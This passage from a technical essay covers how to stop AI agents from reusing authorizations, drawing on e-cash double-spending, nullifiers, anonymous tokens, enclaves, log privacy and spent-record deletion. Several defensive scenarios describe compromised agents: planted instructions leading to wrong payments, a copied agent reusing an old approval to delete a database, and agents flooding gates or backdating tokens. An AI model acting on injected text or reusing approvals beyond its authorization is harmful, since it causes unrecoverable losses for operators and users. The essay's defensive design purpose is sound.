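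The penalty may be weaker than it looks because the same deposit pays for the calls. A user who has spent 95 of 100 dollars has only 5 left to lose. One commenter on the proposal asked what would stop users from slashing themselves by revealing their own key to recover the deposit before the provider has collected its payment. The commenter suggested holding slashed money for a while so the provider could dispute the claim. A demonstration by developers at Zeko, a blockchain project, left out the rate limit and slashing, which they said would add complexity and slow the proofs.

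The promised anonymity also has gaps. Another commenter found that in a second version of the protocol, users sent their encrypted refund total back to the provider unchanged, which let the provider link their requests. Crapis then added a step that disguises the total each time. Another objection in the discussion of *ZK API Usage Credits* is that the deposit is public, so even before the first query, observers can see who pays for private AI services.

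*Anonymous credentials* (2025), by the internet company Cloudflare, approaches the problem from the website's side. It describes AI platforms whose agents visit websites for thousands of users. If one user's agent attacks a website, blocking the platform's address also blocks everyone else's agents. Under *Privacy Pass*, an existing protocol, the platform could allow each user, say, 100 tokens an hour. A website accepts each token once and cannot tell which user it came from. Each token is a random number with a blind signature, much like Chaum's one-dollar note. Chainbound's *Private API Credits* proposes a similar use of Privacy Pass to separate access to paid services from the user's identity.

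Issuing a token takes about half a kilobyte of traffic, so a thousand requests need about 500 kilobytes. A website also cannot cancel the tokens an attacker still holds. The Internet Engineering Task Force's Privacy Pass group was therefore considering two credentials that each work for many requests, Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) and Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC).

| Scheme | How an agent gets several uses | Parallel requests | Result of using a token twice |
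|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass | one token for each request | yes | refusal |
| ACT | the server issues a new credential after each use | no | refusal |
| ARC | the agent derives up to *N* tokens from one credential | yes | refusal |
| *ZK API Usage Credits* | one deposit pays for numbered tickets | yes, in the first version | the provider learns the key and can claim the deposit |

None of the three credentials Cloudflare describes exposes a user who tries a token twice. A website has to answer the agent anyway, so it can check the token at the same time. Blocking reuse this way seems better for agents than detecting it afterwards, because their second attempts are often honest.

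### An honest retry can expose the key

A retry can reveal the payer, depending on how *x* is chosen. *ZK API Usage Credits* sets *x* to a hash of the message. An agent that loses the reply and sends exactly the same message again produces the same point, so the provider learns nothing new. If the agent rewords its question and reuses the ticket, it produces a second point and reveals its key. The same happens if an operator restores the agent from a backup that lists a spent ticket as unused, and the agent uses that ticket for another question. In both cases the owner can lose the deposit even though nobody tried to cheat.

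If the merchant picks *x* at random, even an exact retry can expose the payer, because a merchant with no record of the first attempt will pick a new number. Rial and Piotrowska avoid this in their offline scheme by giving each payment its own description, which determines the challenge. Two deposits with the same description count as one payment deposited twice, and only different descriptions expose the payer. An agent's gate could do the same by deriving *x* from the idempotency key, which stays fixed across retries.

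A predictable *x* allows fraud, though. Chaum and colleagues describe a case in which Alice pays Bob and then tells a dishonest shopkeeper, Charlie, everything she sent. Charlie deposits the same answers, so the bank knows that one of the shops is lying but cannot tell which, and Alice stays anonymous. They prevent this by giving each shop its own fixed pattern of challenges. For agents, *x* would have to include the identity of the gate as well as the action, so that a record copied from one gate would not pass as a use at another.

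The evidence also has to be reliable enough that an innocent user can't be falsely accused. In the basic 1988 scheme, the bank knows Alice's account number and could invent a second payment. A revised version adds secrets that Alice signs at withdrawal and that the bank can learn only if she reuses the coin. A log of agents' actions has the same weakness if the company that writes it also collects the penalties. The obvious protection is to have the agent sign every entry.

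### Whether the threat of exposure works

In the online abstract of *Untraceable Electronic Cash*, double spenders are "punished" by being exposed. Exposure is a punishment only if it has consequences. Someone must be there to hold responsible, the loss must be repairable, and detection must come before the loss grows too large.

A language model has no money to lose, so any deterrent has to work on its operator. A contract or deposit can give the operator a reason to prevent duplicates, but this works poorly if the operator can abandon one identity and create another for free. Hoepman (2008), in *Distributed Double Spending Prevention*, makes this point about peer-to-peer networks, where cheats can rejoin under a new name. He warns that somebody could spend a coin a million times before anyone notices. Some attackers also do not care about the penalty. Androulaki, De Caro and colleagues,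 in *Secure and Privacy-preserving CBDC Offline Payments using a Secure Element*, expect fines to discourage ordinary users but not a state that wants to damage trust in a currency.

The possible loss before detection is roughly

loss ≈ duplicates per hour × cost of each × hours until somebody compares the records

The 40-dollar refund meets all the conditions if it happens twice. The merchant knows the customer and the agent's operator, and can deduct the extra 40 dollars from a later refund or ask for it back. But if a faulty agent repeats the refund every two seconds and the first comparison happens after eight hours, the merchant will have issued 14,400 refunds worth 576,000 dollars. Comparing every minute would limit the loss to about 1,200 dollars. A spending cap could also limit it, but the gate would have to enforce the cap before each refund.

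Detecting reuse afterwards can be too late when the approved action is deleting a database. Suppose a user approves the deletion of a test database, the agent deletes it, and the team builds a new one under the same name. If a copy of the agent then reuses the old approval, it deletes the new database. The log shows which agent did it, perhaps within seconds, but that single reuse has already destroyed the data. A recent backup that the agent cannot delete would let the team restore everything except what people had added since. Without such a backup, the gate has to block the second use.

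The damage from a leaked secret depends on who receives it. If an agent has permission to send a password to a contractor once but sends it twice, the second message does little harm. If the agent instead reuses the permission to send the password to a stranger, the team can still prevent harm by replacing the password before the stranger uses it. A patient's medical history can't be replaced. After a leak, the operator may pay compensation and take more care in future, but it cannot make the history secret again.

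Stolen keys undermine the first condition in all of these cases. If a thief copies Alice's key and spends her coin twice, the two points still give her key, 37. Guarantees that an honest user cannot be found guilty assume that the user has kept the key secret, so the proof of double spending counts against Alice. In the extended version of compact e-cash, the bank could then also trace her honest payments.

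A thief may prefer to trigger the penalty, because under *ZK API Usage Credits* anyone who presents a revealed key can claim the deposit. A thief who has copied *k* can apparently do this without making a second request. Anyone who sees two points also learns *k* and could impersonate the user until the system blocks the key, so an agent should not use that key for any other purpose. The version of compact e-cash that reveals only a public key is safer in this respect.

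The log is still useful after a theft, because a duplicate shows that something has gone wrong, and the operator can then cancel the key to stop further misuse. Chaum and colleagues describe a way for a bank to blacklist a batch of coins after one appears twice, which would stop a thief from spending the rest. A duplicate works as an alarm whoever is to blame, but automatically taking a deposit or suspending a customer is much harder to justify, because the customer may not be at fault.

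### Hardware that refuses to sign twice

Offline payments can also prevent reuse with a tamper-resistant chip in the payer's device. *Objectives and Design Principles in Offline Payments with Central Bank Digital Currency* (Guiraud, Tundis and Winstel, 2025) lists protection against misbehaviour by the wallet's owner as a central objective. The chip has to enforce the bank's rules even when the person holding it tries to break them.

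Brands's design gave part of each coin to such a chip, called an *observer*. According to *Re: Digital Cash* (1994), a mailing-list message, the user never has all the information in a coin, so the user and the chip must cooperate in each payment. Afterwards the chip marks its part as spent or erases it. The design by Androulaki and colleagues leaves most of the computation to a phone, while the chip deletes spent tokens and signs payments. In their tests, a smart card authorized a payment in under 400 milliseconds.

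Videira (2023), in *The offline digital currency puzzle solved by a local blockchain*, argues that extracting a key from such a chip would take ion beams and scanning microscopes, which would cost more than the limited sum in a wallet. Kempen (2024), in *Offline Digital Euro*, is less confident because researchers have broken into state-of-the-art secure hardware, and so relies on cryptography to identify double spenders later. Androulaki and colleagues use the chip to make attacks rare and identify double spenders in case an attack succeeds. Combining the two seems sensible, since the cost of breaking a chip deters people only while it exceeds the value the chip protects.

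An agent's equivalent is a signing key in an *enclave*, a protected part of a processor whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read. The enclave's code signs an agent's action only if it has not already signed for that authorization. Copying the agent does not copy the key, so two copies that use the same enclave cannot both get a signature for the same authorization. A new enclave started with the same permission could sign again, so the issuer has to assign each authorization to one enclave.

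The enclave limits signatures, but anyone who obtains a signed request can still present it at several gates. To prevent this, the signed request has to name one gate, and that gate has to record the requests it accepts. The gates then don't need to check a shared registry for each action. The enclave also cannot determine whether the first request is the right one, so if an attacker's text leads the agent to request the wrong payment, the enclave signs it.

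Whether the operator needs special hardware depends on who distrusts whom. If a company only wants to restrain its own agent, a shared signing service on an ordinary server is enough. A merchant that distrusts the company would need the signatures to come from an enclave that can prove which code it is running. Videira's argument about cost is also weaker here, because a company's payment key may be worth far more than a 100-dollar wallet. *PayOff* (2024) compares offline payment designs partly by who bears the risk of fraud and whether they withstand the failure of a secure chip. A merchant should settle both questions before accepting enclave signatures.

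### Actions for which a log is enough

Chaum accepted payments offline to avoid the cost of asking the bank each time. Few agents have that reason to skip the check, since an agent that has just waited several seconds for a language model can wait a few more milliseconds for a nonce check. If the gate can reach the registry, it should block reuse by default, even for small refunds.

A log is enough for actions that do little harm if repeated and can be corrected, provided the operator is known and the records are compared often enough to keep the possible loss small. Metered calls to an AI service fit well, because the provider can charge for duplicates on the next bill. So do routine reminders, internal bookings that a colleague can cancel, and small refunds to customers with an account. A log also suits a gate that sometimes loses its connection, such as in a warehouse or on a ship. While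 offline, the gate could admit small actions up to a fixed total and hold larger ones until it can check them.

Deleting data without a backup, disclosing a secret to a new recipient and making an irreversible blockchain payment all need a check beforehand. If the gate is offline, an enclave can do part of the check, but for a large payment it is probably better to wait. Any action that an attacker would repeat just to cause damage also needs a check beforehand, because a penalty does not deter someone using a stolen identity.

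Even for small actions, the log has to make duplicates recognisable. If two gates each admit the same refund once, neither log will show a duplicate. The second refund can be detected only by comparing both logs, and only if both entries include the authorization instance, not just a token number.

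## What the action record reveals, and to whom

If a log entry lets two gates recognise the same refund, anyone who reads both logs can also connect the two events. Suppose a company is secretly planning to take over a rival. Its agent buys a credit report on the rival for 40 dollars, a patent search for 75 and copies of land records for 20. Each purchase reveals little by itself, but someone who knows that one agent made all three could guess the plan.

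### What six observers can see

The issuer grants permission for each purchase, the action gate checks it, and a data seller takes the payment and delivers the report. Other operators may share the spent records. An auditor may examine the purchase months later, and some records are public. The table assumes a nullifier set like Zerocash's, in which only a credential's holder knows the secret used to derive its nullifier.

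| Observer | Nonce registry | Nullifier set |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | who received each nonce and, with access to the registry, when they used it | who received a credential, but not which nullifier came from it |
| Action gate | the agent's account, the nonce and the action | the action, and that the holder of some valid credential requested it |
| Receiving service | the order, the payment, and any account or nonce sent with them | the order and the payment |
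| Other operators sharing the store | every nonce, and usually the account it belongs to | random-looking values and when they arrived |
| Auditor | each agent's history | separate events, unless the holder supplies a key that links them |
| Public | nothing if the registry is private; on a blockchain, the payer, recipient, amount and time | nothing if the set is private; on a public ledger, the nullifier, the time and any details of the action that the ledger shows |

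According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), an x402 payment in USDC produces two public events on the blockchain, one for the use of the EIP-3009 authorization and one for the transfer. Neither event shows that an agent made the payment, because every EIP-3009 transfer looks the same. An observer needs another source to learn that the payer's address belongs to the company's agent.

The payment server and the facilitator see more than the blockchain shows. According to *Hardening x402* (2026), in each x402 payment the agent sends them the web address of the purchased resource, a description and a reason, all in plain text. The facilitator could therefore read the rival's name before any money moves, even if a nullifier replaced the nonce.

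What the issuer can see depends on who chooses the secret. Under ERC-8380, the orchestrator derives each salt, so it can calculate every nullifier and recognise every use. This suits a company that supervises its own agents. To prevent the issuer from tracking the agent, the agent has to choose the secret itself, as Alice's computer does in Zerocash.

### The crowd behind a nullifier

A nullifier hides which credential someone used, but only within the set of credentials they could have used. Cachin, Lehnherr and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Number of Untraceable Cryptocurrencies*, call this the *masking set*. If it contains *N* equally likely candidates, an observer has a 1/*N* chance of guessing the right one.

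An operator with three agents and its own nullifier set gets very little privacy. An outsider already knows which company acted and has a one-in-three chance of guessing the agent. If the action was buying a credit report and two of the agents only answer email, the outsider knows the third one did it. For more privacy, the operator would have to use credentials that look the same as those of many other operators.

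Even a large crowd may hide less than its size suggests. Bak (2026), in *zk-X509*, describes a system in which people prove on a blockchain that they hold a digital certificate, such as a Korean or Estonian identity certificate, without showing whose it is. The proof also hides which authority issued the certificate. With about 46 million German, 20 million Korean and 1.3 million Estonian users, the crowd has about 67 million members. But anyone who always guesses "German" is right 68 percent of the time. Bak measures the remaining uncertainty as

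*H* = −log₂(share of the largest group) ≈ 0.56 bits

The issuing country is easier to guess than a fair coin toss, which has an uncertainty of 1 bit, even though each German user still has 46 million others to hide among. Adding issuers protects users most when the issuers are similar in size. If nine more authorities joined with 5 million users each, guessing "German" would still be right 41 percent of the time. Similarly, if a gate accepted agents from ten operators but one operator ran most of the agents, an agent's operator would still be easy to guess.

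Repeated actions can help an observer narrow the candidates further. Some payment systems hide each payer among a small group, called a masking set, chosen for that payment. Suppose the credit report came from one of agents A, B, C and D, and the patent search from one of A, E, F and G. An observer who suspects a single buyer, because both purchases concern the same rival, is left with A, the only agent in both groups. Cachin and colleagues distinguish weak untraceability, which protects each transaction when viewed alone, from strong untraceability, which protects transactions even from someone who has watched the whole history. They prove that strong untraceability requires any two accounts that share a masking set to appear in the same number of masking sets. A Zerocash proof covers every coin on the list, so the observer can't narrow the candidates by comparing small groups.

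### Time, destination and amount

The action itself often identifies the agent, even when the nullifier hides the credential perfectly. Suppose 10,000 agents hold credentials for the same gate, but only 200 of them ever buy credit reports. Of those, 12 are active at three in the morning, and only one has already bought a patent search on the rival covered by the credit report.

Bak lists several such leaks. A registration may fall within Korean banking hours, the money that pays the blockchain fee may come from an account in a known country, and the certificate's expiry date may reveal its issuer, since Korean certificates last one year and Estonian ones up to five. Bak suggests random delays, fresh accounts and rounded expiry dates. Random delays are practical for a patent search that can wait a few hours, but not for a payment whose authorization expires in 60 seconds.

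A provider of AI services can also recognise customers by patterns in their requests. In the discussion of Crapis and Buterin's anonymous usage credits, a former engineer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, pointed out that the server can measure the length of each answer, the delay before its first word and the total time. Over many requests, a simple clustering program might use these measurements to group requests by user, even though the cryptography leaves them unlinked. Agents that repeat the same routine every day may be especially easy to recognise. A user's network address can also identify them. Porcelli (2026), who proposes a system for anonymous access to websites in *Clear Human Web*, concedes that only Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, prevents this.

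Hiding the action from the gate is harder still. Schrock's draft requires the gate to work out the amount, destination, account and other important details itself, because a gate that accepted the requester's own hash of the action could approve one payment and release another. The gate therefore has to see these details unencrypted. ERC-8380's Guard does the same on a public blockchain, and Fatonie and colleagues accept that everyone can see the action.

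A gate can check some conditions without seeing the data. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built a gateway through which a trading agent proves that a client's order is within a limit. The agent sends a commitment to the amount and a 608-byte proof, which took 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 to check. The risk department learns that the order is within the limit but not how large it is. Whoever executes the order still needs the amount, so it is hidden only from the risk department. The proof covers only the committed number, so unless something else ties that number to the real order, a dishonest agent can commit to 100 dollars and place an order for 10,000.

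### Nullifiers that others can guess or calculate

A designer may try to make spent records anonymous by hashing the action:

tag = SHA256(recipient ‖ amount ‖ date)

An attacker who can't reverse a hash can still hash every plausible input and look for a match. For a company with 500 suppliers, a year of possible payment dates and amounts of up to 10,000 dollars, to the cent, there are about 182 billion combinations. A graphics card that tries ten billion a second can test them all in 18 seconds, and the attacker then knows whom the company paid, how much and when. Schrock's draft warns against treating a plain hash of such guessable personal data as anonymous, and recommends long random references instead. Lan and colleagues' context hash for AP2 mandates has the same weakness if the task, agent, merchant and scope are all predictable.

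There are only about 200 country codes, so anyone could hash all of them in advance and compare the results with the hashes on the blockchain. Bak's zk-X509 prevents this by adding a salt, which only the certificate's holder can calculate, before hashing the country.

If a nullifier comes from data that other parties already have, they don't even need to guess. Suppose zk-X509 hashed the certificate's public key together with a wallet number to make each nullifier. The holder's bank and various government websites have copies of the certificate, so any of them could calculate the nullifiers for wallets 0, 1 and 2 and search the blockchain for them. Bak's fix replaces the public key with a signature:

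σ = Sign(private key, *H*(label ‖ registry ‖ blockchain))

nullifier = *H*(σ ‖ wallet number)

The holder keeps σ secret and proves that it is valid for the certificate. The bank can't calculate σ without the private key.

The fix creates a different replay problem because it assumes that a key always produces the same signature on the same text. zk-X509 supports RSA signatures, which do repeat, and ECDSA signatures, which may not, because the signer picks a number for each one. Properly written software derives that number from the key and the text, so the signature repeats. But the proof checks only that the signature is valid, so a holder with modified software could sign the same text with a different number and get a second nullifier and a second registration from one certificate. A system that has to prevent reuse should calculate the nullifier from the secret inside the proof, as Zerocash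 does.

### Why investigators want to link actions

Suppose an attacker plants instructions in an agent on Monday, and on Friday the operator notices one fraudulent payment. The operator has to find everything else the agent did that week. If the registry lists accounts, this takes one search. With unlinkable nullifiers, the fraudulent payments look like purchases by unrelated agents. Preventive monitoring is difficult for the same reason. Twenty payments of 490 dollars from one agent with a 500-dollar limit are suspicious, but with unlinkable nullifiers they look like single payments from twenty different agents.

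Several proposals therefore want agents to be traceable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for records that establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) would tie each agent's code to an operator identified by biometrics. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, emphasise that someone defrauded by an agent needs a person or company to sue. If the agent is anonymous, even a perfect log of its actions does not identify one.

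But a traceable agent exposes its user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that the records needed for audits also allow tracking across services, which can build a detailed profile of the user. An agent that orders medicine, looks up a divorce lawyer and compares loans would leave a more revealing trail than most single accounts. He et al. add that small businesses have good reason not to reveal their legal identity to every platform, because platforms have often used it against them. Porcelli argues that a website usually needs to know only that some person vouches for a visitor, even if the visitor is a program acting for that person.

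Much of this conflict disappears once we specify who wants the information. A company should be able to trace its own agents, since it gains nothing by hiding them from its own security team. A data seller or another operator rarely needs to know what an agent did elsewhere. The difficult case is an outside victim or a public authority with a legitimate reason to identify one agent, because any mechanism that lets them do so can also be used to track everyone.

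### Nullifiers scoped to one service or period

One compromise is to give an agent a different pseudonym for each service and period:

pseudonym = PRF(secret, service ‖ period)

The agent keeps the same pseudonym at one data seller all week, so that seller can count its requests, investigate them together or block the agent until the week ends. Another seller sees a different pseudonym, and the two sellers can't link the pseudonyms. Porcelli regards this as the ideal for websites. If Alice visits three sites, each counts her as one visitor, and together they count three. The idea builds on earlier systems such as Nymble, which blocks misbehaving users without identifying them. For the European Union's planned digital identity wallets, Porcelli uses blind-signed tokens instead, because the necessary proofs can't yet be deployed. With these tokens, a site has no pseudonym to help it recognise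 a visitor it has blocked.

In the takeover case, this would help only if the company bought its three reports from different sellers, because a single seller would see all three under one pseudonym.

Such a pseudonym should not replace the nullifier in the spent records. If a gate used the pseudonym to enforce a single 500-dollar payment, the agent could pay once at every service, and again when the next period began. Fatonie and colleagues' first draft had a similar flaw, because the nullifier included the blockchain's identifier. A copied agent could have taken its credential to a second blockchain and produced a new nullifier that the Guard there had never recorded. They removed the identifier and had the Guard check separately that the credential belongs to its blockchain. Bak makes nullifiers specific to each registry, but there a user is supposed to register once with each. An agent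 that needs both protections should present two values, a nullifier that is the same everywhere for one authorization and a pseudonym for the service.

### Identities that an authority can open

Another approach hides the operator's identity from everyone except an authority, which can recover it under stated conditions. The agent can attach the identity in encrypted form, with a proof that the encrypted text is genuine, and the authority keeps the decryption key. Some offline payment schemes instead reveal the identity automatically after double use, but an honest retry can also expose the operator this way.

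He et al. describe a national system in China, scheduled for launch in the third quarter of 2026, that splits the information between two agencies instead of encrypting it.

1. The Ministry of Public Security checks a person's identity and gives the State Information Center a reference number, but no name.
2. The State Information Center links that number to the public key of the person's agent and issues the agent a credential.
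3. Services see that a verified person stands behind the agent, but not who it is.
4. To trace an agent, a legal authority has to obtain the reference number from the State Information Center and then the name from the ministry.

A thief who copies either agency's database can't identify anyone. But both agencies belong to the same state, and He and colleagues acknowledge that no technical barrier stops it from combining the records improperly. The agencies keep separate logs, which no overseer can currently join into a complete account of a trace. A criminal could also pay someone else to register the agent, and the trace would then lead to the wrong person. Victims can't identify an agent's owner themselves and have to persuade the authorities to act.

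In a *threshold* scheme, a set number of independent parties must cooperate to decrypt an identity. He and colleagues concede that this protects better against abuse. But the parties must manage their keys for years and be available when a court needs them, and in practice the state would probably appoint them.

The Chinese system hides the name, but the pattern of an agent's actions remains visible. The agent uses the same public identifier everywhere, and services that require accountability record each call. Three data sellers who compared their records could therefore find the agent that bought all the reports on the rival. The designers could reduce this exposure by recording only one identification per session, but investigators could then attribute individual calls less firmly.

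The holder can also choose who sees the record. In the Orchard design of Zcash, an *incoming viewing key* shows which payments someone received but not when they spent the money. A *full viewing key* lets its holder calculate every nullifier and so recognise spends too. A company could give an auditor a similar key for each agent, while outsiders would still see values that look unrelated. This works well for regular accounts, but not when an operator refuses to hand over the key.

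### Separate logs and a keyed hash

To stop a replay, the gate only has to check whether it has already accepted an authorization. It doesn't need the names, amounts and destinations that an auditor wants, so an operator can keep just an opaque tag and an expiry time in the spent records. The agent, the action and the authorization instance then go in an encrypted audit log that far fewer people can read. Gopalakrishna's audit log omits the sensitive values too, storing only commitments, hashes of the proofs and the identities of the agents. Anyone who reads it can still link an agent's requests, but can't see the size of an order.

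For the tag, the gate can use a *keyed hash*, which mixes a secret key into the calculation:

tag = HMAC(*K*, nonce)

HMAC is a standard method for this. After the gate verifies the request, it calculates the tag and inserts it if absent, just as it would with a plain nonce. A replay has the same nonce and so the same tag. Someone who steals the store sees only random-looking values. A plain hash of a long, random nonce would also resist guessing, but the issuer and the seller have copies of the nonce, and a leaked debug log may contain one. Anyone with a copy could hash it and find the entry, whereas with HMAC they would also need *K*.

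The gate has to store *K* somewhere other than the database it protects. After replacing *K*, it must also check tags under the old key until every authorization issued while that key was in use has expired. Otherwise, an old nonce would get a new tag and pass again. If both stores record the exact time of each request, a thief who gets both can match the entries by time. Rounding the expiry times in the spent records up to the next hour makes this much harder on a busy gate, but not on one that handles only a few requests a day.

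A keyed hash gives enough privacy when the gate's operator is allowed to know which agent acted. This is the case for a company that controls its own agents, and for most payment companies, which see the payer and the payee anyway. The hash takes microseconds to compute and needs no circuit that could contain a hidden flaw. It is not enough if the gate must not recognise the agent, or if the public has to check for repeats without trusting the gate. A website that receives agents from a large AI platform may be required not to recognise them, but the blind-signed tokens that Cloudflare describes can meet that requirement without a general proof system. An operator needs zero-knowledge proofs mainly when agents must also prove something about a hidden credential, such as that it is on a public list or has enough money left.

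## How large the state grows and when entries can be deleted

A gate no longer needs an entry in its spent records once it would refuse the authorization anyway, say because it has expired. The rule for deletion is therefore

delete an entry only when no later request can use the authorization it blocks

The gate can delete a nonce once its mandate has expired, no matter how recently the nonce was recorded. If a mandate expires at noon on Friday, the gate can delete its nonce just after noon, even if the agent used the mandate at 11:59. If a mandate has no expiry date, the gate has to keep its nonce forever. The nullifier of a Zcash coin also has to be kept forever, because the coin's owner may spend it at any time.

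The rule also restricts how an operator may later extend the time limit on tokens. Suppose a gate accepts tokens for five minutes and then deletes their nonces. If the operator raises the limit to an hour, every token from the past hour becomes valid again, including used ones whose nonces have already been deleted. The operator should first extend how long the gate keeps nonces, wait an hour, and only then extend how long it accepts tokens.

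### From 9.6 megabytes to a terabyte

Suppose a gate admits 1,000 actions a second and stores 32 bytes for each, the length of a SHA256 hash. If it keeps every entry, a year adds

1,000 × 32 × 31,536,000 ≈ 1.01 × 10¹² bytes, or about 1 terabyte

If it keeps entries for five minutes, the registry levels off at

1,000 × 32 × 300 = 9,600,000 bytes, or 9.6 megabytes

A real database needs more than 32 bytes per entry. The eBay measurements imply about 120 bytes, which would raise the figures to 3.8 terabytes a year and 36 megabytes.

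Designers of private blockchains have published similar estimates. *Reducing nullifier set 'state growth'*, a post on the Aztec blockchain project's forum, calculates a low and a high case for a planned version of the network. EthSystems' *Exploring Hardened Shielded Pools*, written in June 2026 by a team then at the Ethereum Foundation, considers private payments at the scale of a large card network.

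| System | Assumptions | Size at 32 bytes per entry |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gate with a five-minute window | 1,000 actions a second | 9.6 megabytes in total |
| Agent gate that keeps everything | 1,000 actions a second | 1 terabyte a year |
| Aztec, low case | 1 transaction a second, 2 nullifiers each | 2 gigabytes a year |
| Aztec, high case | 10 transactions a second, 16 nullifiers each | 161 gigabytes a year |
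| Private payments at card-network scale | 150 million payments a day | 5 gigabytes a day, or 1.8 terabytes a year |

Few companies' agents take 1,000 actions a second, and even at that rate, a terabyte a year is not much for one company to store. At one action a second, the store grows by only a gigabyte a year, so the operator can reasonably keep every entry forever and avoid any mistake in deleting them. A blockchain needs much more storage and computation, because each *validator*, a computer that checks new transactions, needs its own copy and has to search it for every payment.

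Permanent storage also makes flooding more harmful. According to the Aztec post, the Zcash blockchain grew by 0.78 gigabytes a day in the second half of 2022 and quadrupled in size in four months, apparently because someone was sending masses of cheap transactions. That growth includes more than nullifiers, but every nullifier in those transactions has to be kept. A compromised agent that signs its own nonces could flood a gate in the same way. If the gate uses a five-minute window, the extra entries will be gone five minutes after the flood stops.

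### A clock error that lets a used token back in

A gate that deletes entries depends on its clock. It measures a token's age from the time the agent stamped on it, but the entry's age from when the token arrived. If the window is 300 seconds and the agent's clock runs 30 seconds ahead of the gate's, the gate can delete the entry up to 30 seconds before the token expires, and the token can be replayed in that time.

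| Gate's clock | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | A token with the stamp 12:00:30 arrives. The gate records its nonce and pays. |
| 12:05:00 | The entry is 300 seconds old, and the gate deletes it. |
| 12:05:10 | The same token arrives again. By its stamp it is only 280 seconds old, and its nonce is not in the registry, so the gate pays again. |
| 12:05:30 | The token expires. |

For 30 seconds the token is still valid but the gate has no record of it. A legitimate retry would rarely arrive in that gap, but a thief with a copy of the token can wait for it. A compromised agent can make the gap as long as it wants by setting the token's timestamp ahead. If the timestamp is one hour ahead, the token stays usable for an hour after the gate deletes the entry.

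The procedure that Lan and colleagues published has this gap. It rejects mandates that are too old but not those with timestamps in the future, and it keeps each entry for one window after receipt. Under the paper's formula, a lagging clock makes a mandate look younger, so the gate accepts it for too long, while a fast clock makes the gate reject valid mandates. The paper mistakenly attributes those rejections to a lagging clock. It also suggests a tolerance of five seconds. If a gate accepts mandates for five extra seconds but still deletes entries after one window, the gap exists even when all the clocks agree.

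One fix is to calculate the deletion time from the token's timestamp. The gate keeps the entry until 300 seconds after the timestamp, here 12:05:30, and stops accepting the token at the same time. The gate must also reject tokens dated too far in the future. Otherwise, an agent could date a token a year ahead, and the token would stay valid and its entry would stay stored for a year.

Alternatively, the gate can go on counting from receipt but keep entries longer. If it tolerates a clock error of ε in either direction, it rejects stamps more than ε ahead and accepts tokens until ε after their expiry. Entries then need a life of at least

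Δt + 2ε

With a window Δt of 300 seconds and an ε of 30 seconds, the registry must keep each entry for 360 seconds, which increases its size from 9.6 to 11.5 megabytes.

Under either fix, keeping entries a little longer guards against two rarer faults. A worker may check a replayed token's age just before the token expires and then stall for a second. By the time the worker tries to insert the nonce, the gate may have deleted the old entry, so the insertion succeeds. And if an administrator sets the gate's clock back, expired tokens become valid again. An extra hour of entries would take only 115 megabytes at 1,000 actions a second, so there is little reason to choose a small margin.

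### Why Zcash cannot simply delete old nullifiers

Bitcoin's validators keep a list of unspent coins and remove each one when its owner spends it, so they don't need a list of spent coins. The list's size depends on the number of unspent coins, not the number of past payments. Zcash's validators can't remove spent coins because they don't know which coin a payment has spent. They also can't delete a spent coin's nullifier because, as Cachin and colleagues point out, the owner might then spend the coin again. Zcash's lists of coins and nullifiers therefore both grow with every payment.

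If a gate doesn't need to hide which permission an agent used, it can track permissions the way Bitcoin tracks unspent coins. The issuer registers each permission with the gate in advance, and the gate deletes it on use. Even a permission without an expiry date then takes up space only until the agent uses it. The drawback is that when an honest agent retries, the gate can't tell a used permission from one that never existed, so the operator would have to check the action record to tell the agent that its first attempt succeeded. The issuer must also never register the same permission twice.

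Zcash could delete its old nullifiers if it also refused all old coins, but people who had saved those coins would lose them. Bowe and Miers (2025), in *A Note on Notes*, call this the destruction of unspent funds.

Zcash recently did something similar to Sprout, one of its older private pools. A network upgrade called NU7 took effect on 6 November 2026, according to the Zcash Foundation's *ZF Engineering Update* (2026). Radar Digital's *Zcash NU7* (2026) reports that since then nobody can move the 12,224 units of Zcash's currency still in Sprout. Under the deletion rule, validators could now drop Sprout's nullifiers, because the network no longer accepts payments from that pool. But somebody should at least keep a copy, because a future change to the network's rules could release the money, and validators would then need the nullifiers to tell unspent coins from spent ones.

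### Closing the books every month

EthSystems built a prototype that works like monthly bookkeeping. Time is divided into *epochs*, for instance of one month, and the nullifier includes the epoch:

nullifier = hash(commitment, spending key, epoch)

At the end of each month, the network closes that month's set of nullifiers and keeps only its Merkle root, a single hash. Validators check new payments against only the current month's set.

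By itself, this would let Alice spend a coin once a month, because the coin gets a new nullifier every month. She must therefore prove that none of the coin's earlier nullifiers appears in a closed month. For a two-year-old coin, this means about 24 proofs. To avoid making them all when she pays, Alice's wallet keeps one running proof for each coin and extends it at the end of every month. Each new proof also confirms that the previous one was valid, a technique called *incrementally verifiable computation*. A payment then needs only the latest proof, however old the coin is. The coin's commitment fixes the month it was created, so Alice can't leave out the early months.

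The wallet proves that a nullifier is absent by using a sorted list in which each entry also stores the next larger one. Suppose a closed month contains the nullifiers 12, 40 and 95, and Alice's would have been 57. She shows that the entry after 40 is 95, which proves that 57 is not in the list.

To find the entry for 40, though, Alice has to ask a server which number comes just before 57, and the prototype sends this query unencrypted. The server's operator can't match 57 to a payment, because Alice never spent the coin that month, but can tell that somebody at her network address holds an unspent coin. *Private information retrieval*, which lets a wallet fetch a database row without revealing which one, doesn't help here because Alice doesn't know the row number. EthSystems calls this kind of private search the hardest remaining piece.

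A bounded set can still be large. At 150 million payments a day, one month's nullifiers take up 144 gigabytes. Shorter epochs would reduce this but require wallets to extend their proofs more often. Somebody also has to keep the lists from closed months available, at least until every wallet has extended its proofs to cover them. If a month's list disappeared, an owner who had not yet extended a coin's proof to cover that month could no longer show that the coin was unspent.

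Anonymous Zether, a private payment system for Ethereum, discards its nullifiers at the end of each epoch and needs no proofs about earlier epochs. This works because it keeps a running balance for each account instead of separate coins, so a payment made in an earlier epoch has already been subtracted from the current balance. The drawback is that an account can send only one payment per epoch.

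### Groups of accounts that run out

Cachin and colleagues also analyse a way to delete nullifiers in groups. The system divides coins into fixed groups of *k* in advance, and a payment reveals its coin's group but not which coin it is. A group of 16 coins allows exactly 16 payments. After that, every coin in the group has been spent, so the validators can delete all 16 commitments and their nullifiers. This follows the deletion rule without an expiry date.

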